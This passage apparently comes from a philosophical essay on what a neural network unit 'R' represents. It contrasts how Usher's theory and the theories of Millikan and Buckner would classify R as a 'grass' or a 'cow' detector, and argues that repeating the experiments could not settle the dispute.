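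The results could also conflict. R might respond mainly to grass, even though raising its activation makes the network predict legs, no other state responds to cows on sand, and correction reliably turns R into a cow detector. R would then mean "grass" on Usher's object test but could mean "cow" on Millikan's and Buckner's theories. Supporters of each view could agree on every result and on what the network would do next, so repeating the experiments would not settle their disagreement.
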